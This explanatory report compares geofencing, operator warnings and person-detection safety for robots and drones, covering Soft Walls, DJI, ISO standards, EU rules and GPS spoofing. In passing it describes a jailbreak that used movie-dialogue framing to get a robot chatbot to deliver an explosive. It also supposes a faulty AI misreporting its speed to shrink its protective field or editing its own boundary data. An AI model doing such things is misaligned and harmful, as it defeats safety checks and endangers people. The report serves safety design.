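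Less enforcement hardware exists for AI chips. Ma and Forzani designed circuits that would slow a chip's AI work by up to 80 per cent, and tested them in a simulator. They describe other enforcement mechanisms as largely policy proposals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that trusted hardware could certify who is running what and where, which would include location checks on AI chips, but lists efficient design and integration as future work. NASA's Safeguard, the add-on geofence for drones, is older than Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal and closer to a working example of a geofenced machine.

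### RAND's options for robots

Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) consider geofencing from a national security perspective in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, published by RAND, an American research organisation. They worry that an adversary, or an AI beyond human control, could take over large numbers of ordinary robots through a single software update or shared flaw. Their examples include cars blocking highways and drones carrying explosives to fuel tanks. They suggest possible rules for mobile robots, several of which amount to geofencing.

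One option is to require each robot to carry a receiver that responds to special radio transmitters. An oil refinery could broadcast a keep-away signal to drones, and an aircraft could do the same to avoid a collision. Vermeer and colleagues also suggest keep-out zones around especially vulnerable sites and human populations. A transmitter can go wherever the danger is. Officers at the Chandler police operation could have used a portable one to mark their cordon without asking DoorDash to redraw a map.

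But a keep-away signal can't stop a robot that doesn't receive it, and the wire around a supermarket car park has the same weakness. Vermeer and colleagues also leave open whether the receiver would report to the main computer or act on the motors or brakes directly. On the hardware view, it must act on them directly, because a hijacked main computer could ignore the warning.

Another option is to allow software updates only while a robot is at rest and plugged into an authorised charging station. This would keep robots up to date, avoid changes mid-job and give hijackers fewer chances to install their own code. But it would also make the charging station a more valuable target, since a corrupted update there would reach every robot that plugs in. And if boundary data count as software, a robot would not receive a new zone until it next charged, unless a transmitter broadcast it first.

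Vermeer and colleagues have doubts about restricting robots. They see few, if any, restrictions without an economic cost, because most of the capabilities that make a robot dangerous in the wrong hands also make it useful. Governments and companies would have to agree that a restriction is worth that cost. Malicious builders could ignore it, and legitimate ones could follow its wording while defeating its purpose. Inspectors might also be unable to keep up with the number of robots in use.

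These doubts are about bans and restrictions in general, but most of them also apply to compulsory receivers. Someone who builds a drone for an attack will leave the receiver out. This is less of a problem for the danger that worries RAND most, a mass hijacking, because the hijacked robots would be ones that law-abiding companies had built and sold with the receiver installed.

### What the view has to assume

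A monitor can only enforce the boundary it is given, using the position it receives. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) makes the general point that a reference monitor enforces a policy but does not determine what that policy should be. Wang and colleagues assume that people can write adequate rules. The position fix must also be genuine, accurate to within the buffer's margin, and independent of the main computer.

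The view also assumes that the AI cannot reach the monitor physically or electronically. Anderson took physical security for granted, which was reasonable for a computer in a guarded building. Ma and Forzani assume that nobody can alter the chip. Wang and colleagues exclude physical attacks, and give the example of a robot soldering the AI's output to the control circuits. For a delivery robot without arms, the main physical threat is people with tools. A humanoid robot with skilled hands might be able to open its own case or another robot's, so its maker would need a way to detect tampering and cut the power.

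Finally, the monitor must be able to bring the machine to a safe state. The example robot's 4.9-metre buffer was calculated for braking at 1 metre per second squared. If cutting the power only lets the robot coast, slowing at 0.3 metres per second squared, the buffer grows to 7.5 metres, and on a slope the robot may not stop at all. A relay and a spring-loaded brake are usually enough for a slow ground robot, but drones are harder. Vermeer and colleagues want a malfunctioning robot to avoid people first, then critical infrastructure, and then go to a safe place to shut down. A monitor that did this for a drone would need to locate people, probably with cameras and software to interpret the images, and would no longer be small enough to check completely.

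## The case for warning the operator instead of blocking the machine

A monitor that can cut a machine's power takes the final decision away from its operator. Many pilots, drone makers and regulators think the machine should instead warn of the boundary, and the operator should decide whether to cross it and be legally responsible. Speed limiters that a car's driver can override follow the same idea. The main argument for this approach is that a stored map contains only what its makers expected, and emergencies are often unexpected. Pilots and engineers argued about this at length after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when a Berkeley computer scientist proposed geofencing airliners.

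### Soft Walls

Edward Lee's proposal, Soft Walls, would have stopped anyone in the cockpit from flying an airliner into a no-fly zone. In newer, "fly-by-wire" aircraft, a computer processes the pilot's commands before they reach the rudder and other control surfaces. Lee wanted to give that computer a database of no-fly zones and let it alter the commands when the plane neared one, as he explained in Salon's *A no-fly zone for terrorism*.

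Space Daily's *Keeping Hijacked Planes At Bay* (2003) describes an aircraft with a zone on its left. If the pilot banks left, the system counters by banking right, gently at first and then more strongly. In a simplified version, let $p$ be the pilot's command, from −1 for a full left bank to +1 for a full right bank, and let $k$ be the system's own command. The aircraft then carries out

$$u = \min(1,\; p + k)$$

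where $k$ is zero far from the zone and grows as the aircraft approaches. At $k = 0.3$, an aircraft with centred controls drifts to the right, and the pilot has to hold a slight left bank to fly straight. Lee compared the feeling to a strong wind. At $k = 1$, a full left bank only cancels the system's command, so the aircraft flies straight on. Beyond that, it turns right whatever the pilot does.

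The system has to start early because an airliner flying at 130 metres per second (about 250 knots) in a 30-degree bank has a turn radius of about three kilometres.

Blending suits an aircraft better than a power cut-off because an airliner can't stop in mid-flight. The pilot can still give any command that doesn't lead into the zone. In *Force field to repel hijacked planes*, Lee said this would leave enough fine control to avoid a collision with another plane. Lee designed Soft Walls to guard against the person at the controls, but it would have run on the aircraft's own flight computers, so it offered no protection if those computers were faulty.

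His group developed the control algorithms and did some testing. *Soft Walls Implemented Through the Ptolemy II/Flight Simulator* (Ahmadi, 2003) describes a version that ran with a flight simulator. According to Flight International, Boeing's research division collaborated and asked the US Defense Department to fund tests of the algorithms in better simulators and eventually in aircraft.

Honeywell, which makes aircraft electronics, flew a milder system in a small King Air. It added restricted airspace to the database of an existing ground-collision warning. Warwick reported that if the pilot did not respond to a warning within five seconds, the autopilot turned the aircraft away with a manoeuvre of less than 0.2 g. Honeywell also planned a version with Boeing and NASA that would prevent fly-by-wire aircraft from entering no-fly zones.

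Later research suggests that blending can work. Rokhsaz, Steck and Gunbatar (2007), in *Implementation of Automatic Airspace Avoidance in an Advanced Flight Control System*, simulated a light aircraft that approached restricted zones at various speeds, with and without crosswind. Their controller took over gradually and kept the aircraft out while leaving the pilot some control. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a similar handover on a real F-16. But there is no sign that any airline adopted Soft Walls, and the pilots' objections were probably part of the reason.

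### What the pilots objected to

Duane Woerth, president of the Air Line Pilots Association, argued that any component will eventually fail, for the wrong reason and at the worst time. Crews therefore need to be able to overcome the failure. Richard (2003), in *Soft Walls Technology Fights Terrorism*, reported that Woerth compared the system to HAL, the murderous computer in *2001*. Lee answered that HAL's behaviour was more typical of humans than of computers, and that computers had made cars safer. This does not fully answer Woerth's point, because even if computers fail less often than people, a crew with an override can still correct some of the computer's failures.

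Pilots had already accepted some limits in software. *Safety in Avionics* (Evans, 1999) describes the "hard" constraints that Airbus programmed into its aircraft to reduce the risk of over-controlling. An airline pilot whom Salon quoted under a false name would accept software that prevents a stall, but not software that "takes navigation into its own hands". This distinction makes sense because a stall in an airliner is almost always bad, while the harm from crossing a line on a map depends on the circumstances.

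In Grumpy01's online forum thread *Soft Walls. or Who's flying the airplane?*, one pilot imagined flying into a microburst, a violent downdraught, with restricted airspace as the way out. American regulations let a captain break any flight rule in an emergency, and this pilot intended to use that authority. Lee himself mentioned an engine fire near a restricted zone. To turn the aircraft away, the software might send more fuel to the burning engine, which no pilot would do.

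Lee answered that no emergency on board justifies endangering large numbers of people on the ground. He told Salon that it would be better to lose the aircraft and everyone in it than to have it land on Fifth Avenue. This is convincing for central Manhattan, but much less so for a zone around an isolated government site, or for an aircraft that only needs to cut across a zone's edge to reach a runway. Lee acknowledged that where to draw the zones was partly a political, military and ethical question. Salon predicted that towns would lobby to have their main streets included. Several pilots in the forum thread noted that a hijacker kept away from the famous targets could crash into a residential area instead.

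An accident near Washington in the summer of 2003 shows how a boundary can create dangers its designers did not plan for. Dale Roger, flying a rented Cessna with two passengers, circled outside the city's restricted zone for more than an hour because air traffic controllers could not find his flight plan. He told them he was short of fuel, and 20 minutes later the plane came down in the trees, AVweb reported. All three people survived with minor injuries. Nothing physically prevented Roger from entering the zone, and he could probably have flown straight in if he had declared an emergency. Soft Walls around the same zone would have kept him out even then.

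Lee's other main reply was that pilots should compare Soft Walls with the alternatives. The US government had put anti-aircraft missiles around Washington, and other inventors wanted to let ground controllers take over a hijacked plane. Soft Walls would leave the pilot more authority than either. This is a good argument if governments would shoot down an airliner that strayed. Lee said he was surprised that pilots remained "openly hostile".

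### The override dilemma

An override would answer most of the pilots' objections, but a hijacker could use it too. Lee's white paper therefore proposed to "prohibit override in any form". It ruled out a switch on the aircraft. An override from the ground seemed possible, but attackers might break into the radio link or compromise the person who could authorise it.

Honeywell met the same objection from pilot groups and, as a compromise, suggested giving pilots special passwords or some other means of regaining control, according to Pope (2008) in *Avionics Update*. A password might stop a hijacker who doesn't know it and can't force the crew to reveal it, but it would not stop a pilot who wants to crash.

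In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into a mountain in the French Alps. The captain could have prevented the crash, but he could not get back in through the reinforced door. The airline had installed the door to keep hijackers out, as Scientific American's *Can Airlines Protect Passengers from Malfunctions and Misuse?* explains. Heinrich Grossbongardt, an aviation consultant, told DW's *Germanwings crash* that an airliner's collision warnings go only to its pilots, so there is no backup when a pilot is the threat.

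Whether an override does more good than harm depends on numbers that nobody has. Roughly, it is worth having if

$$r_e L_e > q\, r_a L_a$$

Here $r_e$ is how often a real emergency or a fault in the system makes crossing the boundary necessary, and $L_e$ is the harm if the aircraft can't cross it. $r_a$ is how often someone attempts an attack, $q$ is the share of attackers who manage to use the override, and $L_a$ is the harm from a successful attack. Lee thought $L_a$ was large enough to settle the matter. Woerth's argument was in effect about $r_e$, because faults in aircraft are far more common than hijackings. Honeywell's passwords were meant to reduce $q$.

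### DJI's geofence

A small drone carries nobody and can do much less damage than an airliner, so blocking it risks less harm and also prevents less. DJI, the largest maker of civilian drones, voluntarily introduced geofencing in 2013 and for over a decade blocked its drones from restricted areas, with an override for people who had a reason to fly there. It added zones after a customer's drone crashed on the White House lawn.

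A major update in November 2015 added temporary restrictions, for example above a forest fire. *Why Your Drone Can't Fly Near Airports Anymore* (Leswing, 2015) reports that the drone warned the user near a restricted area and would not enter it. In some zones, users could unlock the drone themselves after verifying their identity with a phone number and a credit card. This answer to the override dilemma differs from Lee's and Honeywell's. Almost anyone could get past the boundary, but DJI would have a record of who did. That discourages people who fear being caught, though it does little against an attacker with a stolen card.

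For stricter zones, users had to apply to DJI and wait for an employee to review the request. Senator Chuck Schumer introduced a bill to require geofencing on every drone sold in the United States, but it stalled.

DJI then replaced the blocks with warnings, country by country. Britain, Belgium, Germany and France were among the first, in January 2024. Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed in June, and the remaining EU countries were due to switch in January 2025. The change took effect in the United States on 13 January 2025 (DJI, 2025). The former no-fly zones there became "Enhanced Warning Zones" based on FAA data, and the app now alerts pilots without stopping them.

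In a follow-up article, DJI argued that regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight and had not made geofencing compulsory in more than ten years. It also said that its own zones around airports confused pilots because they followed an international standard that did not always match the FAA's map. Pilots who had received instant approval from the FAA's automated system still had to wait for DJI to unlock the drone. For police and rescue teams, such delays could lead to deaths. This resembles the pilots' argument about emergencies, but here the people in danger are on the ground.

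DJI also maintained that its geofence had always been for education, never enforcement. That is hard to reconcile with its 2015 statement that drones would not, by default, fly into or take off in sensitive locations. The company denied any political motive, but heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones* considered it unclear whether American import restrictions on DJI had played a part.

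Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, was among the critics. He wrote that there was "substantial evidence" that automatic geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety, and that the change could matter most for pilots who know little about airspace rules. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones in restricted* (2025) quotes his posts alongside a collision from the week before. A DJI drone weighing less than 250 grams hit a Super Scooper, a firefighting aircraft working on the Los Angeles wildfires, and the damage to its wing put it out of service temporarily.

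The collision shows the damage a careless drone flight can do, but it is weak evidence about DJI's decision because it happened before 13 January, while the old geofence was still in use in the United States. If anything, it is an example of blocking that failed, perhaps because the drone had not received the data for the zone around the fire.

A count of incursions before and after the change would be better evidence. DJI reported "no evidence of increased risk" in Europe but published no figures with this claim, and there seems to be no independent count for either Europe or the United States. Researchers could make a reasonable comparison because European countries switched at different times. If blocking mattered, incursions by DJI drones should have risen in France and Germany from January 2024, relative to countries that switched a year later. Researchers would need to correct for the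 number of flights and for changes in reporting. For now, little public data supports either DJI's reassurance or Schulman's warning.

### Identification and penalties

If drones no longer block their pilots, something else has to discourage people from ignoring the warnings. Regulators rely mainly on identifying and punishing pilots. The FAA's Remote ID rule, finalised in 2021, requires most drones in the United States to broadcast an identity code, their position and the location of their operator or take-off point. DJI compares Remote ID to a licence plate. A police officer with a receiver can use it to locate the pilot, though it doesn't stop the drone.

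Remote ID can't identify a pilot whose drone isn't transmitting. Pilots can switch it off on DJI's drones under 250 grams, and the one that hit the Super Scooper may not have been transmitting, so the FBI had to look for its pilot by other means. Anyone planning an attack can build a drone without Remote ID.

The European Union combines Remote ID with "geo-awareness". Member states publish digital maps of their drone zones, and many ready-made drones must be able to load this data and warn the pilot of a possible breach. The rules let manufacturers decide whether the drone also blocks the flight. A geo-awareness system needs the same position fix and boundary data as a geofence that blocks, so an error in either will affect both systems in the same places. But a warned pilot who can see the drone has a chance to notice the error.

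In May 2026 the FAA proposed letting owners of sensitive sites such as refineries, railway facilities, amusement parks and state prisons apply for an "unmanned aircraft flight restriction" over their property. Congress had asked for this in 2016, with a deadline of January 2017 (DroneXL, 2026). sUAS News' *No-Fly Zones for Drones* (2026) calls the restriction a "virtual no trespassing sign". It would generally reach up to 400 feet, stay within the property lines and last up to five years before renewal.

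FAA (2026) explains that the restriction would be a legal designation only and would not create a physical barrier or authorise the owner to set up a geofence. Commercial pilots and certain other operators could still cross a standard zone if they broadcast Remote ID, notified the site and crossed as quickly as practicable. Entering a stricter type of zone, mainly for military and intelligence sites, would require permission from both the responsible agency and the FAA. Violators could face fines, loss of their pilot certificate or, in some cases, criminal charges.

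The FAA expects the main benefit to come from law-abiding pilots staying away, which would let guards concentrate on the remaining drones. That is useful even though the restriction won't stop an attacker. For this to work, each site would need equipment to receive Remote ID signals. In a scenario with just over 9,000 sites, the FAA estimates total costs of $21 million to $31 million a year, or very roughly $2,300 to $3,400 per site. The rule was still a proposal when the comment period closed on 6 July 2026.

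Warnings and penalties also do nothing about technical faults. If a drone loses its radio link and drifts towards an airport, the pilot may see the warning and be unable to act on it.

### When no human is operating the machine

Patrick Lin, a philosopher who works on the ethics of technology, told Gizmodo that replacing airline pilots with AI would prevent another Germanwings crash only if no human could reach an override button. The override dilemma therefore remains even without a pilot. At a delivery company, one hijacked staff account might let the whole fleet cross the boundary.

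The case for warnings also assumes that somebody receives the warning, understands the situation and has something to lose. If an AI model drives the robot, the model could receive the warning, and a capable model might handle an unmapped emergency better than any fixed rule. But a faulty or hijacked model can ignore a warning as easily as a hijacker can ignore a cockpit alarm. Penalties fall on the company rather than the model. They give the company a reason to test its robots carefully, but it can't prevent a failure it didn't foresee.

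The warning could instead go to a person in a control room. Honeywell's system gave the pilot five seconds to respond. In that time, the delivery robot from the earlier sections travels 7.5 metres, more than its 4.9-metre buffer. Someone supervising dozens of robots may need much longer. The robot therefore has to stop at the buffer by itself and wait for permission to go on.

This arrangement keeps the human decision that pilots and DJI wanted, and it suits a slow ground robot better than an airliner because a robot on a sidewalk can usually wait while someone checks a request, which an airliner can't do in mid-air. The company therefore has time to ask a second employee to confirm, limit the permission to a single crossing and record who gave it. Each step makes the override harder to abuse but adds some delay.

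The delay becomes a problem when the stopped robot is in the way. An override for police officers would have helped with DoorDash's robot in Chandler, but a company can't easily tell a real officer from an impostor. Giving every police department a code would bring back the weakness of Honeywell's passwords, and far more people would know the code.

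## The case for protecting people instead of fencing places

Blocking and warning both concern where a machine may go. Engineers who design safety systems for factory robots usually start with people instead, asking how near the machine is to someone, how fast it is moving and how hard it could hit. On this view, a boundary is a poor guide to danger. A geofence that works perfectly would keep the delivery robot out of the school yard at midnight, when the yard is empty. It would still allow the robot onto the sidewalk outside at three in the afternoon, when it is full of children, and would not stop the robot from running into them.

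### From cages to distances

For decades, factories kept robots and people apart with fences. A typical robot arm was bolted to the floor inside a cage, and opening the gate cut its power. The arm couldn't leave, so the cage was there to keep people out, whereas a geofence limits where the robot can go. Light curtains and laser scanners later replaced some of the fencing, but the robot still stopped whenever anyone came in.

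In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that share their space with workers. Control Design's *ISO/TS 15066:2016 takes a step closer to human-robot interaction* describes two of its methods. Power and force limiting lets the robot touch a person but keeps the contact too weak to cause pain. Speed and separation monitoring tracks the distance between the robot and the person, and the robot slows down, backs away or stops to maintain that distance.

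Sharif (2026), in *Rethinking robotic safety*, argues for a "virtual cell" around every robot, a safety zone that grows and shrinks as the robot and nearby people move. Sharif founded the robot safety company 3Laws and so has a commercial interest in the idea.

### The separation distance

Speed and separation monitoring requires the robot to stay at least a protective separation distance $S_p$ from any person:

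$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

The example below uses figures from *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026), which studied people reaching into the workspace of a small robot arm. The person's hand approaches at 0.8 metres per second and the arm at 0.3. The arm takes 0.08 seconds to react and another 0.15 to stop.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
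|---|---|---|
| $S_h$ | how far the person moves while the robot reacts and stops | 0.8 × 0.23 = 0.184 m |
| $S_r$ | how far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 0.3 × 0.08 = 0.024 m |
| $S_s$ | how far the robot moves while braking (here at a steady rate) | 0.3 × 0.15 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.023 m |
| $C$ | how far a hand can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it | 0.080 m |
| $Z_d$ | error in the person's measured position | 0.020 m |
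| $Z_r$ | error in the robot's own position | 0.020 m |
| $S_p$ | total | about 0.35 m |

More than half of the total comes from the person's movement. At 1.6 metres per second, the walking speed that safety standards normally assume, the distance grows to 0.53 metres.

*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) uses the same relation in the other direction, to find the highest safe speed at a given distance $S$. If $v_h$ is the person's speed, $a$ the robot's braking and $T$ its reaction time, and $C$ now covers all the fixed margins, the result is

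$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{v_h^2 + (aT)^2 + 2a(S - C)} - aT - v_h$$

The delivery robot brakes at 1 metre per second squared after a half-second delay. If a pedestrian walked towards it at 1.6 metres per second and the margins added 0.2 metres, the robot could drive at its full speed of 1.5 metres per second only when the pedestrian was at least 5.3 metres away. It would have to slow to 0.8 metres per second at three metres and be stationary at one metre, so it would hardly ever move on a busy sidewalk.

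Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, point out that standard monitors cause needless stops because they assume a person keeps moving at a constant speed. They instead used measurements of the person's acceleration to predict how close the person would get during the worst-case stop. They tested the method on a real robot arm, though pedestrians are harder to predict than a worker at a bench.

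Limiting the force is an alternative to keeping a distance. Engineers treat the part of the body that the robot might hit as a spring with stiffness $k$, and set a maximum force $F_{\max}$ for it. The robot's speed must then stay below

$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_r m_h}{m_r + m_h}$$

where $m_r$ and $m_h$ are the effective masses of the robot and the body part. For a 50-kilogram robot, a body mass of 40 kilograms, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a limit of 280 newtons (plausible figures for a blow to the chest), the top speed is about 0.38 metres per second. That is a slow shuffle, so a robot that has to keep up with pedestrians can't rely on gentle contact alone.

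### Fields that change with speed

A safety laser scanner sweeps a beam across a flat plane and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. Engineers program an inner protective field, where any object stops the robot, and an outer warning field, where any object slows it. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a fixed robot arm whose speed falls linearly as a person moves from the outer edge of the warning field to the edge of the protective field. If the protective field ends at one metre and the warning field at three, the arm runs at half speed when a person is two metres away.

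One fixed field would suit only one speed, so a mobile robot's scanner stores several and selects among them using readings from wheel sensors. Designers usually size these fields so that the robot stops before hitting someone standing in its way, without allowing for a person walking towards it. Including the 0.2-metre margin, the delivery robot's field has to reach about 0.6 metres ahead at 0.5 metres per second, 1.2 metres at 1 metre per second and 2.1 metres at 1.5 metres per second. In a turn, the scanner selects a field that bends towards the inside of the curve.

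To pass through a narrow gate, a robot must slow down before it switches to a smaller field. Before it speeds up again, it must switch back to the larger field and find it clear. The speed reading also has to come from sensors that the main software can't alter. Otherwise, a faulty AI could report a low speed, get the smaller field and drive at full speed.

### What the standards cover

ISO (2025) published the current edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, in February 2025. It absorbs much of ISO/TS 15066. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the separation-distance formulas are now in a binding annex, and the standard ties them more closely to the reliability of the electronics that apply them. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the part for robot manufacturers requires more than 20 safety functions,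 up from just a few in the 2011 edition, and that the revision adds cybersecurity requirements.

But ISO excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public from that part, so it does not apply to a delivery robot on a sidewalk. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks. ISO is drafting another standard for industrial mobile robots, again only for workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access.

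Legged robots fit these standards badly. Most are written for robots that are fixed in place or stable on their own, according to an IEEE study of humanoids (2025), whereas a humanoid has to keep balancing and may fall over if its power is cut. ISO's standard for such robots, ISO/CD 25785-1, is still a committee draft. Work on it began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, so it would be finished around mid-2028. It too covers only industrial sites. China's industry ministry has proposed at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, including some on safety, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

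*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) shows the practical difficulty of guarding the open side of a humanoid's work area with a light curtain. The required distance between curtain and robot grows by 1.6 metres for every second the robot needs to stop, and a humanoid's stopping time depends on its balancing software and where it is in its stride. The robot can also walk towards the curtain, so the engineers had to restrict its route and speed. They built the safety chain from highly rated components but did not claim certification for the complete robot.

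### Nvidia's Halos for Robotics

That distinction between certified components and a certified robot also applies to Halos for Robotics, which the chip maker Nvidia launched in 2026. It combines a computer module, safety software and example designs for robot makers. Nvidia describes part of the module as "SIL 3 capable". SIL stands for safety integrity level, a scale from 1 to 4 for the reliability of a safety function. The label means engineers could use the part in a level 3 function. A robot's stop function also includes its sensors, software and brakes, which need assessing too.

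One example design uses cameras on the walls and ceiling of a warehouse to help a driverless forklift load trailers. The forklift's own sensors tend to mistake the trailer walls for obstacles, so the forklift crawls or stops. When it is inside the trailer and the cameras detect no workers in the loading area, the system temporarily switches off ("mutes") the forklift's onboard safety functions. The system turns them back on when someone enters the area, or when a separate program detects a blocked camera, a lost connection or unusual images.

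Nvidia says this gives higher throughput and more reliable protection than onboard sensors alone, but its announcement contains no measurements of either. The AI could also overlook a worker even when the cameras have a clear view. In that case, the program that checks image quality may not detect a problem, and the forklift's own safeguards will be off.

The testing company TÜV Rheinland inspected the trailer-loading design as a safety concept, but this does not certify a working forklift. Nvidia says outside assessors have confirmed that its underlying technology meets safety standards, and its base software has automotive certification. Nvidia also runs an accredited laboratory that inspects how customers build Halos into their products, but customers must still get final certification from an outside agency. Agility, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, is using the laboratory. The announcement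 includes no example of a robot with Halos that has completed the process.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

European law both protects people and limits where machines can go. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets safety requirements for machinery and applies from 20 January 2027. It leaves aircraft and ordinary road vehicles to other laws, but a sidewalk delivery robot probably counts as "autonomous mobile machinery".

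Such a machine must meet one of two conditions, or both if the manufacturer's risk assessment requires it. It must operate in "an enclosed zone fitted with a peripheral protection system", meaning physical barriers or protective devices around the edge, or carry devices that detect "any human, domestic animal or any other obstacle in its vicinity" that could create a risk. A geofence alone would probably not satisfy the first condition, because it confines the robot but doesn't keep people out. On an open sidewalk, the manufacturer would have to rely on detection.

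The regulation contains something close to a geofence for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". The control system of such a machine must not make it act "beyond its defined task and movement space". For all machines, the manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including during a learning phase. A delivery robot that edited its own boundary data to save time would break this rule if the change put it on a railway crossing. The manufacturer can choose how to prevent such changes, so the law does not require separate hardware.

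A machine that needs a remote supervisor must not run unless the supervision is active. This requirement works like a robot mower's permission signal. The supervisor can only start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position, and the machine must still perform its safety functions by itself.

A British government memorandum on the rules, in the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), confirms that safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning always need an outside assessment. The regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a person-detecting network that learns in the factory and never changes afterwards.

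In July 2026 the European Union moved the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery out of its general AI law. The European Commission must now write them into the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) gives vision systems that detect people as an example of the AI affected, and says the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. The British government expects few current machines to meet the high-risk test.

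### What detecting people leaves unprotected

Supporters of boundaries reply that software for recognising people is much harder to check than a polygon test, because it has to find people who are crouching, carrying boxes or half hidden behind a parked van. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that the separation distance must also allow for hardware faults and for the software's longest possible running time, not just its average detection time.

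This is a good argument against relying on cameras alone, but a much weaker one against laser scanners. A scanner stops the robot for any object in its field, so it doesn't need to recognise people, and it doesn't need a satellite signal or a map either. On a sidewalk, though, the robot will also stop for bins and overgrown hedges, and the scanner's flat beam can miss whatever lies above or below it.

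The other part of the reply is harder to answer, because a robot that protects only the people near it can drive into an empty electrical substation or onto a railway crossing. At the crossing, the people in danger are on a train still far outside the scanner's range. Protective fields would not have kept DoorDash's robot out of the police operation in Chandler, although they might have kept it from bumping into an officer.

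Deliberate misuse widens the gap. Scheffler, writing for the University of Pennsylvania, describes how instructions framed as movie dialogue got a chatbot controlling a robot to deliver an explosive device. A robot could do this while keeping a safe distance from every pedestrian on the way. A stay-out zone around the target might stop it, but only if someone had already drawn one.

Safety standards already make some use of boundaries. An ISO standard for farm machinery (ISO, 2024) covers how to prevent autonomous machines from accidentally leaving their operating zone. A tractor in a large field may not meet anyone all day, but it could hit someone if it strayed onto a road at the field's edge.

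### The facts in dispute

The value of a geofence depends first on where machines injure people. If most injuries happen inside permitted areas, better detection of people will prevent more of them than a better geofence. Accident reports that recorded the machine's position and its permitted area could show where injuries happen for each type of machine.

The case for hardware enforcement depends on how often the position fix is wrong near a boundary and whether the machine's software can access the monitor. The case for warnings depends on how often crossing the boundary is the right decision and whether operators respond in time. The case for detecting people depends mainly on how often the sensors miss someone in rain, in a crowd or at dusk.

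Protective fields suit a robot whose main risk is accidents, because they work wherever the robot goes. The boundary matters more if the greater risk is that a person or an AI will deliberately send the robot somewhere it shouldn't go.

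## Can the machine's position be trusted?

A boundary can keep a robot off a road or out of a substation only if the robot's position is measured correctly. The independent monitor described earlier relies entirely on the position its receiver reports. If the delivery robot is 20 metres outside its zone but the receiver reports a position 10 metres inside, the relay stays closed and the robot keeps moving, even though every part of the monitor is working as designed.

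*SAFEGUARD*, by Young, Dill and colleagues, describes satellite positioning as a single point of failure for drone geofences. Adding a second satellite receiver helps little, because many of the conditions that cause position errors in one receiver will also cause them in the other.

### Four ways a position goes wrong

Ordinary GPS error is the mildest problem. *Positional Accuracy of Portable GPS Devices during Different Ride Conditions* (Engleman, Vega and colleagues, 2022) reports an average error of 6.68 feet, or about two metres, for five GPS units on a moving electric scooter in open countryside. The delivery robot needs 1.9 metres to react and brake, so a four-metre buffer would cover the average error but not much larger ones.

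Buildings cause larger errors, because a signal may bounce off a wall before reaching the receiver. If the detour adds 30 metres, the measured distance to that satellite is 30 metres too long. If the building also blocks the direct path, the receiver can use only the reflection. Penn State's *GPS Error Sources* names reflections as a main reason GPS works poorly, or not at all, on narrow streets between tall buildings. Errors of tens of metres are common there, enough to place a robot's measured position on the wrong side of the road. Receivers can ignore satellites less than 15 degrees above the horizon, whose signals are the most likely to bounce. But this leaves fewer satellites, all higher in the sky, which makes the position more sensitive to the remaining errors.

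A receiver may also lose the signal altogether, as it often does indoors, underground or under jamming. Jamming can make a fix less accurate before the receiver loses it. *GNSS Interference in the Baltic Sea* (2025), by GPSPATRON and Gdynia Maritime University, reports measurements from a detector on the Polish coast. Position errors there rose from the usual 3–5 metres to more than 35 during interference, according to Shipping Telegraph's *GNSS interference became a growing challenge in Baltic Sea*. The test point P in the earlier polygon example was about 35 metres from the nearest edge. With an error that large, a fix at P no longer shows that the robot is inside its zone, so a receiver that keeps reporting positions in these conditions is more dangerous than one that stops.

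Spoofing is the worst case for a geofence because the receiver may show no sign of trouble. The European Commission (2025) says that a growing number of users experience errors of hundreds of kilometres every day, often without realising it. A robot with a top speed of 1.5 metres per second could easily reject a jump that big as impossible, but a false position that stays close to the true one is much harder to notice. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), written for airlines, considers spoofing a greater safety risk than jamming because pilots usually notice jamming at once, while a false position sometimes triggers no warning in the cockpit.

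### How common interference has become

The best figures come from aviation. IATA, the airlines' trade association, counted 28.1 losses of GPS per 1,000 flights in 2021, 39.9 in 2023 and 57.1 in 2025. The 2025 figure is provisional and may still rise. The aircraft record these losses automatically, so the count doesn't depend on whether pilots report them.

Airlines report a steeper rise. Between 2023 and 2025, their reports of jamming increased by 67 per cent and of spoofing by 193 per cent, according to IATA (2026). Some of that increase may be due to better reporting. But if spoofing is growing faster than jamming, the trend is bad for geofences, because a robot can be programmed to stop when jamming leaves it without a position fix, whereas spoofing gives it a false one.

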